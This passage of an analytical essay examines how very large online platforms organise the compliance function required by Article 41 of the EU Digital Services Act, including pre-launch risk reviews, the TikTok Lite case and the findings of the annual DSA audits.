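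This evidence is good, but it doesn't come from an experiment. A bank whose directors become more cautious may strengthen its risk department and cut its risky lending in the same year, and the department would then appear to have caused a change that the directors caused. The result held up in the paper's tests for this kind of problem, though statistical tests cannot rule the problem out completely.

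The larger difficulty is applying the result to platforms. The study measured losses that fall on banks and their owners, which give a bank's directors a financial reason to listen to their risk officer. The harms in Article 34 fall mostly on users and the public, and reducing them can cost the platform revenue. The study therefore supports the idea that an independent function can restrain a company, but mainly where restraint also serves the company's interests.

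### Choices that the law leaves to the board

The board must first decide whether the head may also hold another post. Article 41 lacks the bank directive's exception for simpler institutions, and its phrase "distinct responsibility" suggests a dedicated head, but the article does not plainly forbid a combined role. A useful test comes from *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a data protection officer may have a conflict of interest if their other post involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data.

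At a platform, that test would rule out a head of compliance who also runs trust and safety, because that person decides which measures to take against the risks. A data protection officer or the head of a DMA compliance function would pass more easily, since those are monitoring jobs too, but the two roles can still conflict. For example, a strict age check may protect minors but require the company to collect identity documents, so a head of compliance who was also the data protection officer would have to argue both sides. A large provider has little reason to accept this conflict. A combined role is easier to defend at a small organisation such as the Wikimedia Foundation, as long as the head has enough time for it.

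A separate department is a safer place for the compliance function than the legal department, because the general counsel also defends the company before the Commission and the courts. A compliance officer in the legal department may have to tell the board that a feature is unlawful after a colleague has advised that it is lawful. The EDPB raises a related concern about law firms that serve as a client's data protection officer and also represent that client in data protection cases. Many companies would naturally choose the legal department because its lawyers know the DSA and product teams often consult them before a launch, so the function would hear of new features early. To keep these advantages, a separate department should have its own lawyer and a right to see launch reviews. If the function stays in the legal department, the general counsel should have no power to edit its reports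 or set the head's pay.

A single compliance officer meets the legal requirement but would struggle at any large platform. Google Ireland's directors are responsible for risk ratings on five services, and one person could hardly test them all. The work also needs several kinds of knowledge. A lawyer can interpret Article 35, but someone else may have to judge whether an experiment showed that a safety measure works. Several data protection authorities told the EDPB that organisations lacked deputies, which leaves nobody to do the work when the officer is ill, on leave or burned out. Even a team of three or four would reduce that risk. Since only the head is protected from removal, the charter could require the head's consent before the company dismisses or transfers another compliance officer.

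The team also needs someone on the board to argue for its resources. In the EU's new anti-money-laundering rules, *Compliance functions* (European Union, 2024) requires banks and other covered firms to name one executive director as "compliance manager", who must ensure that compliance has enough staff and money. A separate compliance officer does the daily work. A platform could voluntarily copy this arrangement by having one director present the function's budget. The head should still report to the full board, so that this director cannot filter the head's warnings.

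Article 41 gives the least guidance on how to pay the head. A bonus linked to user growth or advertising revenue would reward the head for staying quiet about problems with a profitable feature, and the board would find it hard to reconcile with its duty to prevent conflicts of interest. EU banking law, by contrast, requires banks to pay control staff according to goals linked to their own function, independently of the results of the business they oversee.

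A bonus for a positive audit conclusion would encourage the head to hide weaknesses from the auditor, and a bonus based on the number of warnings would encourage trivial ones. It would be better to reward completed work, such as testing the main risk measures on schedule and following up every objection until management answers it. Shares in the parent company are harder to avoid, because they make up much of senior pay at many technology companies. The board could replace them with cash or keep them to a small part of the head's pay. The board should not pay the head less than the executives whose work the head examines, because a low salary would undermine the "stature" that paragraph 1 requires.

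## Doing the year's work: risk assessment, advice, monitoring and contact with regulators

Even with a good charter, a head of compliance needs information and work from people who report to someone else. Product managers know what the next feature does, data scientists know how many teenagers use it, and lawyers know what the company has already told the Commission. Article 41(3) lists six tasks but doesn't divide the work between the compliance function and these other teams. The table shows one workable division.

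| Task | Who does the underlying work | What the compliance function does | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with regulators | Lawyers and engineers gather data | Receives requests, sets internal deadlines, checks answers | Register of requests and replies |
| Ensure that the company finds its risks and acts on them | Product and safety teams | Tests ratings and measures, objects, goes to the board | Written objections and answers |
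| Organise the audit | Each team supplies its own evidence | Plans the work, follows up recommendations | Evidence index and tracker |
| Inform and advise | The function itself | Trains staff, gives opinions on planned changes | Dated advice beside the final decision |
| Monitor compliance with the DSA | Operations run daily checks | Runs its own tests on samples | Test results and repairs |
| Monitor codes of conduct | Teams that carry out the commitments | Tests each commitment | Result for each commitment |

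### Who writes the risk assessment and who approves it

In its 2025 risk report, Google covers approval in a single paragraph. Central staff, the "risk owners" and the leaders of each service approved the results. In a separate sentence, Google says that the compliance function "ensured that the risks were properly identified and reported" and that the measures were reasonable, proportionate and effective, which is nearly the wording of Article 41. The paragraph doesn't explain how the function ensured this, or whether it ever changed a rating.

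This division of work is sensible, but whoever checks the scores needs a record of how they were reached. EY recommended that Google document its reasons for the scores in enough detail for an auditor to reproduce them, and Google says it did so for the 2025 assessment. The recommendation suggests that some earlier scores were hard to retrace, both for the auditor and for any compliance officer working from the same file.

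A compliance officer could also challenge the preparedness scores in Google's report, which rate the strength of existing safeguards. The highest scores mostly went to the most serious risks, and Google took this as confirmation that it puts resources in the right place. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if staff disliked reporting a high residual risk and scored safeguards generously where the danger was greatest. The officer could test this by having someone rescore a sample of safeguards without seeing the risk ratings.

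Second, the officer should ask which of the company's own design choices appear in the risk assessment's list of causes, because product staff have an obvious reason to blame people outside the company. Article 34 covers risks that stem from the design of the service as well as those caused by bad actors. Google names highly motivated bad actors as a continuing source of risk. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review of the risk reports that platforms published in November 2025, found that the platforms still framed systemic risk mainly in terms of bad actors.

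The third challenge is finding out whether the measures work. KGI's *Measuring Risk II* (2026) compared the 2025 EU risk assessments of Snap and YouTube with internal documents from lawsuits in the United States. Both companies could measure risks and evaluate safety features internally, but KGI found little evidence in their public assessments that those features reached users or worked. The gap between the companies' internal research and their assessments may be smaller than it appears, because published assessments leave out confidential material and documents from a lawsuit are not a fair sample of a company's research. A compliance officer with access to internal research can make the same comparison before the report goes out.

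Some published risk ratings come with too little information for readers to check them. ECNL (2026), a European non-profit that works on civil society law, notes that TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without any substantive information on the underlying assessment. If the internal file also lacks this information, the compliance officer should send the rating back.

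### What "ensuring" can mean

Officers can't take risk measures themselves, so their duty to "ensure" effective ones can be read in two ways. One reading makes the officer a guarantor of the result, who has failed if the company leaves a serious risk untreated.

This is the ordinary meaning of the verb, and the history of the article supports it. The DSA adapted the task from banking law and added the part about measures, which seems deliberate. An officer who acts as guarantor also has a strong argument in meetings, since nobody can expect officers to answer for measures they think are useless.

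But people who answer for a result want to control it. A guarantor would reasonably ask for a veto over launches, then for a say in design, and might soon be running part of the safety operation. Nobody in the second line would then check that part. A guarantor would also have a motive to rate the remaining risk as low, because a high rating would show that the guarantor had failed.

The other reading makes the officer an overseer, who ensures that operational staff assess every risk, that the evidence supports the ratings, and that the board hears about any gap. This reading fits the rest of the law better. Articles 34 and 35 place the duties to assess and mitigate on the provider, and Article 41(5) makes the board accountable for the arrangements that ensure sound risk management. The head of the compliance function also has a right to warn the board, which would be of little use if the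 head could simply order the problem fixed.

But monitoring compliance is already a separate task in the same list, so the second task adds nothing if "ensuring" only means monitoring. The overseer reading also lets an officer review a well-kept file, declare the process sound and leave a harmful feature unchanged.

The best solution is probably for the compliance officer to oversee the work and pursue each objection until the product team or the board resolves it. Suppose that strangers can message minors on a social network and the product team proposes a warning screen. The officer thinks it is too weak and asks for a trial, which finds that most teenagers dismiss the warning. The objection stays open until the team adopts a measure that works or the board accepts the remaining risk in writing. Because the officer hasn't designed anything, they can still judge the next proposal independently.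 "Ensuring" means more than monitoring here, because the officer may not drop the matter after reporting it. If the board accepts a risk that Article 35 requires the provider to reduce, the provider is still in breach, but the officer has done their job.

The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings the national coordinators together, publishes a yearly report on systemic risks with the Commission. Like the first edition, published in November 2025, the July 2026 report collects measures that platforms use but does not call any of them good practice. It has no section on compliance functions or boards, and it states that it should not be treated as guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35.

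### Assessing a feature before launch

In addition to the yearly assessment, Article 34 requires a provider to assess risks before it deploys any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on them. Otherwise, a feature launched between yearly assessments could cause harm before it was assessed. The article doesn't define "critical" or specify who decides whether an impact is critical.

Regulators sometimes omit the qualifier "critical" when they describe the duty. In one explanation, the European Commission refers to new functions likely to have "an impact" on the risks, and the European Board for Digital Services uses a similar phrase. These summaries don't change the law, but a provider that assesses new functions only in extreme cases should expect to be challenged.

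Companies can enforce the duty with a launch gate, a fixed point in the release process that a feature can't pass without a decision. A workable gate might have five steps:

1. The product team describes every planned change that will reach EU users and answers a few screening questions. Does the change reward people for spending more time on the service? Can minors reach it? Does it touch a subject that the Commission is investigating?
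2. The compliance function decides whether the impact could be critical. It also looks at a sample of the changes that the product team considered harmless.
3. For a critical feature, product and safety staff write the assessment, and the function comments on it in writing.
4. A named executive decides on the launch, or the board does if the function still objects. The release software keeps the feature switched off in the EU until someone files the decision.
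5. After launch, the team compares what happened with what the assessment predicted and reports the difference.

The second step matters most because a product team that screens its own features is deciding whether to delay its own launch, and it will usually be under pressure not to. The fourth step needs the software lock because an engineer who hasn't read the policy won't know to follow it.

Google calls its pre-launch risk assessment an "off-cycle" assessment. In 2025 EY recommended that the template state whether the new feature had affected the service's inherent risk or its preparedness, and that it include a section on the factors listed in Article 34(2), such as recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and data practices. Both are basic items for a pre-launch form. Google agreed to change the template, and EY recommended doing so by 28 February 2026.

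Experiments are harder to fit into a process that requires assessment before launch. Platforms often try a feature on a small share of users first, and Article 34 doesn't say whether this counts as "deploying" it. Requiring a full assessment before every experiment would deprive the assessors of data they need, but exempting all experiments would let a company reach millions of people through a series of tests. A reasonable compromise would be a short assessment for small trials with adults and a full one before wider release. Evidence from another market can also help. Google launched AI Overviews, its generated summaries of search results, in the United States before the EU, and says it based some of the EU safeguards on that experience.

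Reviewing a product before launch takes time. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by advisers who have worked with most of the designated platforms, reports that companies have slowed or postponed some launches because of EU laws including the DSA. Some of these delays may have prevented harm and others may have served only to complete paperwork, but the article has no data to show which were which.

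According to the European Board for Digital Services, the provider must also send the report of a pre-launch assessment to the Commission and the home coordinator, and publish it.

### TikTok Lite

TikTok Lite shows what happens when a company can't produce the assessment. TikTok launched this separate version of its app in France and Spain in April 2024. According to Lacourt (2024), in *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*, its main novelty was a rewards programme for users over 18, who earned points by watching videos, liking content, following creators and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins for tipping creators.

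Almost any screening questionnaire would have flagged the programme. The Commission had opened its first proceedings against TikTok on 19 February, and EUbusiness reports that these already covered suspected addictive design and weak age verification. Two months later, TikTok began paying people to keep watching, and the programme's age limit depended on the checks under investigation.

On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for the risk assessment that the company should have made before the launch. It allowed 24 hours for the assessment and until 26 April for other information, according to CDE Almería's *Commission asks TikTok for more details on risk assessment*. TikTok missed the 24-hour deadline. Such a short deadline mainly tests whether the assessment already exists, since a company can hardly write a credible one overnight.

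The Commission opened a second set of proceedings on 22 April, for suspected breaches of Articles 34 and 35. Euronews (2024) reported new deadlines of 23 April for the assessment and 3 May for the rest, with a possible fine of up to 1% of annual income or worldwide turnover for a late reply. The Commission also said it intended to suspend the rewards programme, for a renewable period of 60 days according to Agence Europe's *TikTok lambasted for second time by EU*. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) records that Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, demanded "compelling proof of its safety". An ordinary pre-launch check would have required TikTok to show this in advance, rather than under threat of suspension.

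TikTok itself suspended the TikTok Lite Rewards programme on 24 April. It later offered to withdraw the programme permanently from the EU and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. The Commission made both commitments binding on 5 August, so breaking either would automatically breach the DSA. The case lasted 105 days, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), and was the first DSA case the Commission closed.

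TikTok withdrew the programme without conceding a breach, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*. The case therefore produced no ruling on what counts as a critical impact. TikTok could have argued that a programme for adults in two countries did not have a critical impact, but a written screening decision from before the launch would have strengthened that argument.

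The Commission's account doesn't mention TikTok's compliance function. The company's compliance officers may not have heard about the launch in time, may have thought the programme harmless, or may have objected and been overruled. The first problem would call for earlier notice, the second for better screening questions, and the third for more authority. A pre-launch review with written decisions would at least show which of these changes the company needed.

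The underlying issue continued after the rewards programme. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It provisionally concluded that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing.

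### Advice and monitoring

Most of a compliance officer's advice never reaches the board. For example, a product manager might ask whether a new pop-up needs a reporting button, and the team adds one after the officer says yes. The officer should still keep this advice in the same system where the team records its decision. If the advice is in a private email and the decision is in a project file, nobody can later tell whether the advice influenced the decision.

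Monitoring tests whether the company does what the advice and policies require. According to Google's audit reply, the option to report illegal eBooks and audiobooks through the Android Play Store app was missing for some users from January to the end of May 2025 because someone had switched it off by mistake. Users could still report through other routes, and Google restored the option in June. An automated weekly test from an EU account would probably have caught the fault within days. On YouTube, 23 sets of terms were missing in two of the EU's 24 official languages, a gap the company could have found with a spreadsheet.

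Operational teams should run such checks themselves. At Google Play, for instance, the Trust & Safety team validated user numbers before publication, according to the audit report Google published. The compliance function then tests whether the teams run the checks and repeats a sample of them.

The function must monitor voluntary commitments in the same way. The EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech became part of the DSA framework in January 2025, and seven very large platforms subscribed to it. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* found that five of them, including Facebook and YouTube, covered it in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok had not yet included its commitments, and X did not report on each of its commitments individually. The audits for 2025–2026 are the first to cover the code on disinformation. A compliance officer should start testing whether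 the company meets a code's commitments as soon as it signs, because the first audit may cover months that have already passed.

### Answering the Commission and the coordinator

Answering regulators' requests often requires knowledge that the compliance function lacks. The DSA allows the Commission and the home coordinator to demand an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of a recommender system. The compliance officer has to find engineers who can explain the system, then check that the answer still matches their explanation once lawyers have edited it. Providers must also keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years, and the officer should know where they are before regulators ask for them.

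A candid risk assessment can hurt the company. EU Reporter's *Digital Services Act* notes that the Commission opened an investigation into Snapchat based partly on its risk reports from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Lawyers who see this will want the company to admit less in next year's report. The compliance officer can best reply that a vague assessment may itself breach Article 34, and that the company's research can surface anyway, as it did in the American lawsuits. A report that discloses a risk and describes a measure against it, with a date and test results, is easier to defend than one that omits a risk the company's staff have measured.

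### Organising an audit that covers the function itself

The independent audit takes up much of the compliance function's year. The first audit of X ran from March to late August 2024, according to X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), and EY spent more than seven months collecting evidence for its 2025 report on Google Play. The function has to assign each obligation to someone who can explain it, index the evidence, arrange demonstrations of the systems and follow up on missing answers.

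The compliance function is also preparing evidence about itself, because the audit covers Article 41, which sets the requirements for the function. A head of compliance could show the auditor the meetings that went well and suggest interviews with the product managers who like the function.

Article 37 offers some protection by requiring the provider to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer oral and written questions, and refrain from "hampering, unduly influencing or undermining" the audit. If the auditor could not examine something, it must explain why in its report, so a file that the provider openly withholds should come to light. At Google, management signs the statement that the service complied, and EY, the auditor, addresses its report to the board, so the head of compliance controls neither document.

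None of this prevents the compliance function from choosing flattering evidence, so the provider should assign the Article 41 part of the audit to someone else. Internal audit or a director can supply that evidence and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor should also choose its own interviewees, starting with product managers who have rejected the function's advice, and meet the board without the head of the function present.

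The provider selects and pays the auditor. X replaced FTI Consulting after the firm's critical first report, which included negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) found that every other provider kept its auditor. A provider can have innocent reasons for changing auditors, but the board should record the reasons and should not leave the choice to the head of compliance.

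After the audit, the compliance function turns recommendations into tasks that someone can check. EY advised Google to track target and actual dates for implementing, validating and closing each risk measure, along with any problems and any measures it had dropped or merged. Google answered that it would "evaluate potential improvements", which is too vague for a compliance officer to test. The commitment needs a named owner and a deadline, and the officer should close the item only after seeing the new tracker in use.

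### How failure shows

The easiest check is whether a feature's risk assessment is dated before its launch. If it is dated later, the pre-launch review failed or didn't exist. A board can ask for both dates for every major launch of the past year, and for the date compliance first heard about each one. A compliance officer who learns of launches only when they become public is not involved in the decisions, whatever the organisation chart shows.

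To identify ignored requests, the compliance function should log every request it makes to a product team, with a deadline, and report to the board how many are overdue and who has yet to answer. If one team is late every quarter and its manager faces no consequences, the function lacks the authority that Article 41(1) requires. The directors should also read a few of the requests, because the log will show no overdue requests if the function has stopped sending difficult ones.

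The effect of the function's advice is the hardest part of its work to see. A director or internal auditor could take ten launch decisions from the past year and compare the proposal before the function's advice with the feature that users received. Some proposals will have needed no changes. But if none of the ten changed and nobody wrote down why, the company is probably treating the function as a formality. Compact reports that second-line teams at the platforms are growing and that compliance is becoming part of the design process. The comparison is still worth repeating every year, because a larger team can also produce advice that nobody follows.

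## How auditors test the function, and what they found

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which supplements the DSA, sets the detailed rules for the yearly audit. Most of these rules apply to every audited duty, so an auditor tests the compliance function with the same methods it uses for advertising labels and complaint forms.

### From the provider's file to the auditor's conclusion

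The provider gives the auditor a description of its internal controls for each obligation, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an account of who decides what, including the role of the compliance function. Under the regulation, these controls include the measures that compliance officers and the board take to monitor compliance. The auditor therefore grades the function under Article 41 and also relies on it when deciding how far to trust the company on its other obligations.

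How much an auditor trusts the compliance function affects how much work the auditor does. The auditor has to estimate the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, which depends on how easily the company could break the rule (inherent risk), how likely the company's controls are to miss a breach (control risk) and how likely the auditor is to miss it too (detection risk). A weak compliance function means a high control risk, so the auditor should look harder at every duty the function is supposed to monitor.

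The auditor also needs criteria for what counts as compliance and a materiality threshold, below which an error is too small to matter. It bases the criteria on information the provider supplied, including benchmarks, so the company has considerable influence over the standard it is audited against. Some benchmarks are at least precise. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that Facebook defined "timely" handling of a user's complaint as handling it within 72 hours. An auditor can check whether the company met that limit, even if people disagree about whether three days is too long. The main terms of Article 41 are harder to quantify. Google Ireland, for instance, set the benchmark that a board is actively involved if it has the opportunity to ask questions.

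Auditors can check compliance by testing the control or by testing the result directly, which they call a substantive test. For example, Article 41(6) requires the board to approve risk strategies every year. To test the control, the auditor looks for the routine that leads to the approval, such as an agenda item that the company secretary must close by August, and checks that it worked. In a substantive test, the auditor looks for a minute recording the vote. The minute proves that the board approved the strategies this year, but it is weak evidence about next year, when the person who remembered to put the item on the agenda may have left.

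The regulation requires auditors to examine the controls for each obligation and analyse other evidence of compliance. It requires "tests" of the obligation itself, meaning measurements, experiments and similar checks, only where the auditor considers them necessary or has reasonable doubts.

In the first round of audits, auditors relied heavily on direct evidence. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that 79.5% of audit procedures were either direct tests or a mixture of direct tests and tests of controls, and noted that platforms had little time to prepare. Some companies' controls were still a problem a year later. Zalando often had controls in place, but according to KPMG, its auditor never found them sufficient to support a conclusion on their own.

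The auditor must reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence. There are three possible conclusions:

- **Positive**: the provider complied with the obligation.
- **Positive with comments**: the provider complied, but the auditor has remarks on the provider's benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not change the verdict.
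- **Negative**: the provider did not comply.

A provider that receives "positive with comments" has passed. In an Article 41 audit, this category lets an auditor who thinks the provider has defined "active involvement" too generously record that concern without failing the provider.

In practice, auditors also decline to give a conclusion when they lack the evidence, a fourth outcome they take from their professional standards. In 2024 they did this on several obligations at nine of the 19 services.

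The regulation also requires auditors to examine the compliance officers' work a second time, when they audit the risk assessment and the measures against risks. They must evaluate how the officers performed their tasks of ensuring, advising and monitoring, and how the board took part in decisions about risk. No other part of the audit rules comes as close to testing whether the function has influence. But the findings are part of the basis for the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35, so someone who reads only the Article 41 pages of a report may miss them.

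### One negative conclusion is enough

The auditor combines its conclusions on individual obligations into one overall opinion for the service. The opinion is positive if every conclusion is positive, "positive with comments" if at least one conclusion is positive with comments and none is negative, and negative if any conclusion is negative.

In the second round of audits, EY examined 352 obligations across Google's five services, about 70 per service, and found that Google Ireland had complied with 331 of them, or 94%. All five services still received a negative overall opinion. They would have received one even if each service had failed only one obligation, which would have put the compliance rate at 98.6%.

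The rule is hard to satisfy even for a service that meets nearly all its obligations. If a service has a 99% chance of passing each of 70 obligations, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all of them is 0.99 to the power of 70, or about 49%, so it has roughly even odds of a negative opinion. In practice, failures tend to cluster, which makes the odds of passing all of them somewhat better. In 2025, only 6% of conclusions across all platforms were negative, but 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. One of these was X, whose auditor gave no negative conclusions but cited the number of open Commission investigations.

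Google (2025) objects that this "binary standard" does not accurately show how far a service complies, and adds that a negative conclusion might concern only how a company documents its compliance. The first objection is fair, because an opinion that nearly every service receives cannot help a regulator distinguish between services.

The 94% isn't a good measure either, because it gives every obligation the same weight, so a missing translation of the terms of service lowers it as much as a failure to protect minors. It also depends on the auditor. In the first round, some auditors left out duties they could not yet test, others passed them, and Zalando's auditor listed them without giving an opinion. The conclusions on the separate paragraphs of Article 41 are much more informative than the overall opinion or the percentage.

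### Results for Article 41

KPMG's Dutch firm compared the published reports after each of the first two rounds, covering 19 services in 2024 and 23 in 2025. Temu and XNXX also had a report due in the second round but had not published one by December 2025.

In 2024 auditors commented most on paragraph 2, which covers the head of compliance. Of 19 services, one (5%) received a negative conclusion and three (16%) received a positive conclusion with comments. Besides the missing management bodies, auditors criticised a lack of active involvement in the audit and a failure to set up formal procedures for managing risk.

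The table gives KPMG's figures for 2025. With 23 services, each 4% stands for a single one.

| Paragraph of Article 41 | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent function with authority and resources | 96% | – | 4% | – |
| 2. Qualified, independent head | 92% | 4% | 4% | – |
| 3. The officers' six tasks | 92% | 4% | 4% | – |
| 4. Contact details for regulators | 96% | – | 4% | – |
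| 5. Governance arrangements | 92% | 4% | 4% | – |
| 6. Yearly approval of risk strategies | 92% | 4% | 4% | – |
| 7. The board's time, involvement and resources | 88% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Auditors reached 161 conclusions on Article 41, one for each of its seven paragraphs at 23 services. Of these, 148 (92%) were positive, compared with 79% for all DSA obligations together. Auditors had remarks on paragraph 2 for two of the 23 services, compared with four of 19 the year before. KPMG concludes that awareness of the DSA within compliance functions has improved significantly and that the officers are performing their core tasks.

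The marks look stranger beside those for the work that the function is supposed to oversee. Only 32% of conclusions on risk assessment (Article 34(1)) were positive without comments, and only 30% of those on measures against the risks (Article 35(1)). Most of the rest had comments or were missing. But two services received a negative conclusion on Article 35(1), and only one received a negative conclusion on the compliance officers' tasks. At least one auditor must therefore have found that a provider had failed to take the required measures but that its compliance officers had done their job, which includes "ensuring" that the company takes them.

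Both findings can be right if the officers only had to oversee the measures, not guarantee that they worked. Or the auditor may have assessed the articles one at a time and never compared the results.

KPMG has a stake in the audits it compares. It was TikTok's auditor in the first round, according to Holznagel, so its comparisons cover its own network's work as well as its competitors'. It also advises companies on DSA compliance. Anyone can check its counts against the published reports, but its judgement that compliance with Article 41 is "largely effective" is harder to check and deserves more caution.

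### The platform that failed

All seven negative conclusions in 2025 concerned the same platform, which KPMG does not name. It was probably Wikipedia.

The main evidence that the platform is Wikipedia is that it failed every paragraph of Article 41, including paragraph 4, which only requires a provider to send regulators a name and contact details. It would be odd for an auditor who graded each paragraph separately to fail a company on that. But the auditors of two services, Wikipedia and Stripchat, gave one conclusion for each whole article, and KPMG copied it to every obligation under that article, so one negative conclusion on Article 41 would appear in the chart as seven. Stripchat had no negative conclusions, while Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service. This is an inference, because a provider with almost no compliance function could also fail all seven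 paragraphs one by one.

KPMG attributes the failure to gaps in documentation and governance. It reports that one platform, presumably the same one, lacked a clear compliance structure, which undermined its internal controls. It lists the documentation gaps for all platforms together: missing approvals from the head of the function, limited staff engagement, too little evidence of the function's role, authority and reporting lines, and no structured training on the DSA. It does not separate the gaps that led to a negative conclusion from those that led only to a comment.

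If the platform was Wikipedia, its result changed completely within a year, since in 2024 it was the only service without a negative conclusion. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteer editors, reports that the firm Holistic AI carried out that audit. X was the only provider to change auditors between the two rounds, so Holistic AI presumably carried out both of Wikipedia's audits.

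The auditor probably became stricter or checked things it had not checked before, since a compliance function is unlikely to deteriorate so much in twelve months. If so, the auditor's earlier positive conclusion was weak evidence of compliance. KPMG had already noted that the 2024 report, unlike 17 of the other 18, did not follow the usual international standard for such engagements, and that it was unclear which standard the auditor had used instead.

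The size of the organisation may matter too. In a small non-profit, the person responsible for compliance may sit near the engineers and settle most questions by talking to them. An auditor who asks for charters and signed approvals will have trouble distinguishing this arrangement from having no compliance function.

### The third round

Providers were still publishing the third round of reports in early December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), an early overview, examines four topics other than the compliance function in the filings of 12 services: the Commission's guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. KPMG published its first two comparisons in February 2025 and January 2026, so comparable figures on Article 41 for the third round will probably not appear until early 2027.

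The third round of audits should test the function somewhat harder, because it covers more voluntary commitments. It includes the code on disinformation for the first time, and Compact expected reports on the hate speech code from all seven platforms that signed it. An auditor who finds a broken commitment has reason to ask whether the compliance function knew about it.

For the protection of minors, auditors can also use the guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own practices with these guidelines. This makes auditors less dependent on the definitions that companies propose. The Commission has published no such guidelines for Article 41.

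### What a positive conclusion proves

A positive audit conclusion on Article 41 usually establishes that the company has appointed a head of compliance, adopted a charter and given the head a way to report to the board, and that the board met and approved what it had to.

Suppose two video services have identical charters, minutes and training records. At one, engineers redesigned three features last year because the head of compliance objected to them. At the other, the head of compliance raised the same objections and received polite written replies, but all three features launched as planned. An auditor who reads the charter, checks the reporting line and confirms that the function gave advice would give both services a positive conclusion.

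Critics' main complaint is that the audits are mostly procedural. DSA Observatory reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that, on risk management, auditors had largely checked that the company had documented a process for assessing risks, linked the risks to measures, and produced paperwork that broadly matched the Act's formal requirements. The second-round reports use similar language. BDO described its task at X as evaluating the company's "systems and processes".

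Holznagel makes the same criticism in more detail, mainly using EY's first audits of Facebook and YouTube. For Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added Meta's definitions where there were any. Holznagel found no case in which EY interpreted the law in substance or called one of Meta's definitions insufficient. At YouTube, EY inspected the thresholds and reasons behind the risk scores, but it is unclear from its report whether it ever questioned them.

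Holznagel's best example concerns a different duty, the DSA's requirement that very large platforms offer users a feed that is not based on profiling. Facebook and Instagram offered one, but campaign groups complained that users could not choose it once and keep it. EY did not mention the problem and had not worked out that the law might require the option to be effective. A compliance function can also exist without being effective if the product team accepts its advice in a meeting and returns to the original plan a month later.

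Daphne Keller, a scholar of platform law, argues that the law rewards what companies can document. The audit results fit this argument fairly well. In 2025, Article 16(5) received the largest number of negative conclusions, with auditors failing 43% of services. It requires a platform to tell people promptly what it decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors can measure the delay in hours and see whether a message mentions the right to complain. They failed only 5% of services on the duty to assess systemic risks, which depends far more on judgement, although they commented on another 45%.

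Another, innocent explanation is that failures may simply be more common in these messages, because a large platform sends an enormous number of them and a fault in one template can affect them all. But the incentive exists either way. When an auditor criticises missing evidence of the function's authority, the quickest remedy is to write a document about that authority. The improvement on paragraph 2 between 2024 and 2025 could reflect stronger heads of compliance, better files or both, and the published conclusions don't show which.

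### How auditors and the Commission answer

EY's main defence is that interpreting the law is not an auditor's job. Its agreement with Meta excludes opinions on legal interpretation, and its report leaves Meta to define ambiguous terms. This defence has a real principle behind it, because an auditor who invents a definition of "sufficient authority" and then fails a company for not meeting it is close to making law, and another auditor might invent a different definition.

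Holznagel replies that nobody can assess compliance with the DSA without deciding what it requires. Auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but Holznagel sees this as an advantage because several institutions would then be interpreting the law.

Holznagel has the better argument on Article 41. No detailed rules exist to replace the company's definition of independence, so if the auditor accepts that definition, it may stand until the Commission opens a case.

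Some auditors have given no opinion on obligations that the Commission is investigating. EY argued that it could not form an opinion on those obligations for Facebook because the investigation might produce significant contrary evidence. The European Contact Group, which represents the large accounting networks, had published a paper on how investigations could affect the audits, and KPMG found that reports without an opinion followed the paper's reasoning. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for withholding an opinion on this ground and points out that FTI Consulting audited X's risk management while a case was open.

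These omissions matter for the compliance function because auditors must evaluate how compliance officers and the board handled risk as part of the audit of Articles 34 and 35. In the first round, EY skipped the main risk duties at Facebook, and KPMG did the same at TikTok. Both audited Article 41, but their evaluation of how risk was handled led to no conclusion on the main duties. In 2025 auditors still gave no conclusion on Article 35(1) for four of the 23 services. The Commission's investigations had caused this at several social media platforms, so the closest review of the function's work was missing in some of the cases that most concerned regulators.

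Auditors can also fairly point to how often they fail companies, and some judge the substance of a company's reasoning. Pornhub refused again in 2026 to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push people towards less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, as Scott and Jahangir report. An auditor willing to reject a company's reasoning about age checks could also reject its reasoning about the independence of its head of compliance.

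The Commission set out its position most clearly in the regulation it wrote before the first audits, which requires auditors to evaluate the compliance officers' work and assess whether measures against risks are effective, in part by comparing how the provider addressed the risks before and after it introduced the measures. An auditor who only confirms that documents exist therefore does less than the rules require. Holznagel concedes, however, that most of the detailed provisions concern how the provider carried out its assessment, which may encourage auditors to check only procedure. The regulation sets out special methods for auditing risk assessments, risk measures, crisis responses and codes of conduct, but none for Article 41.

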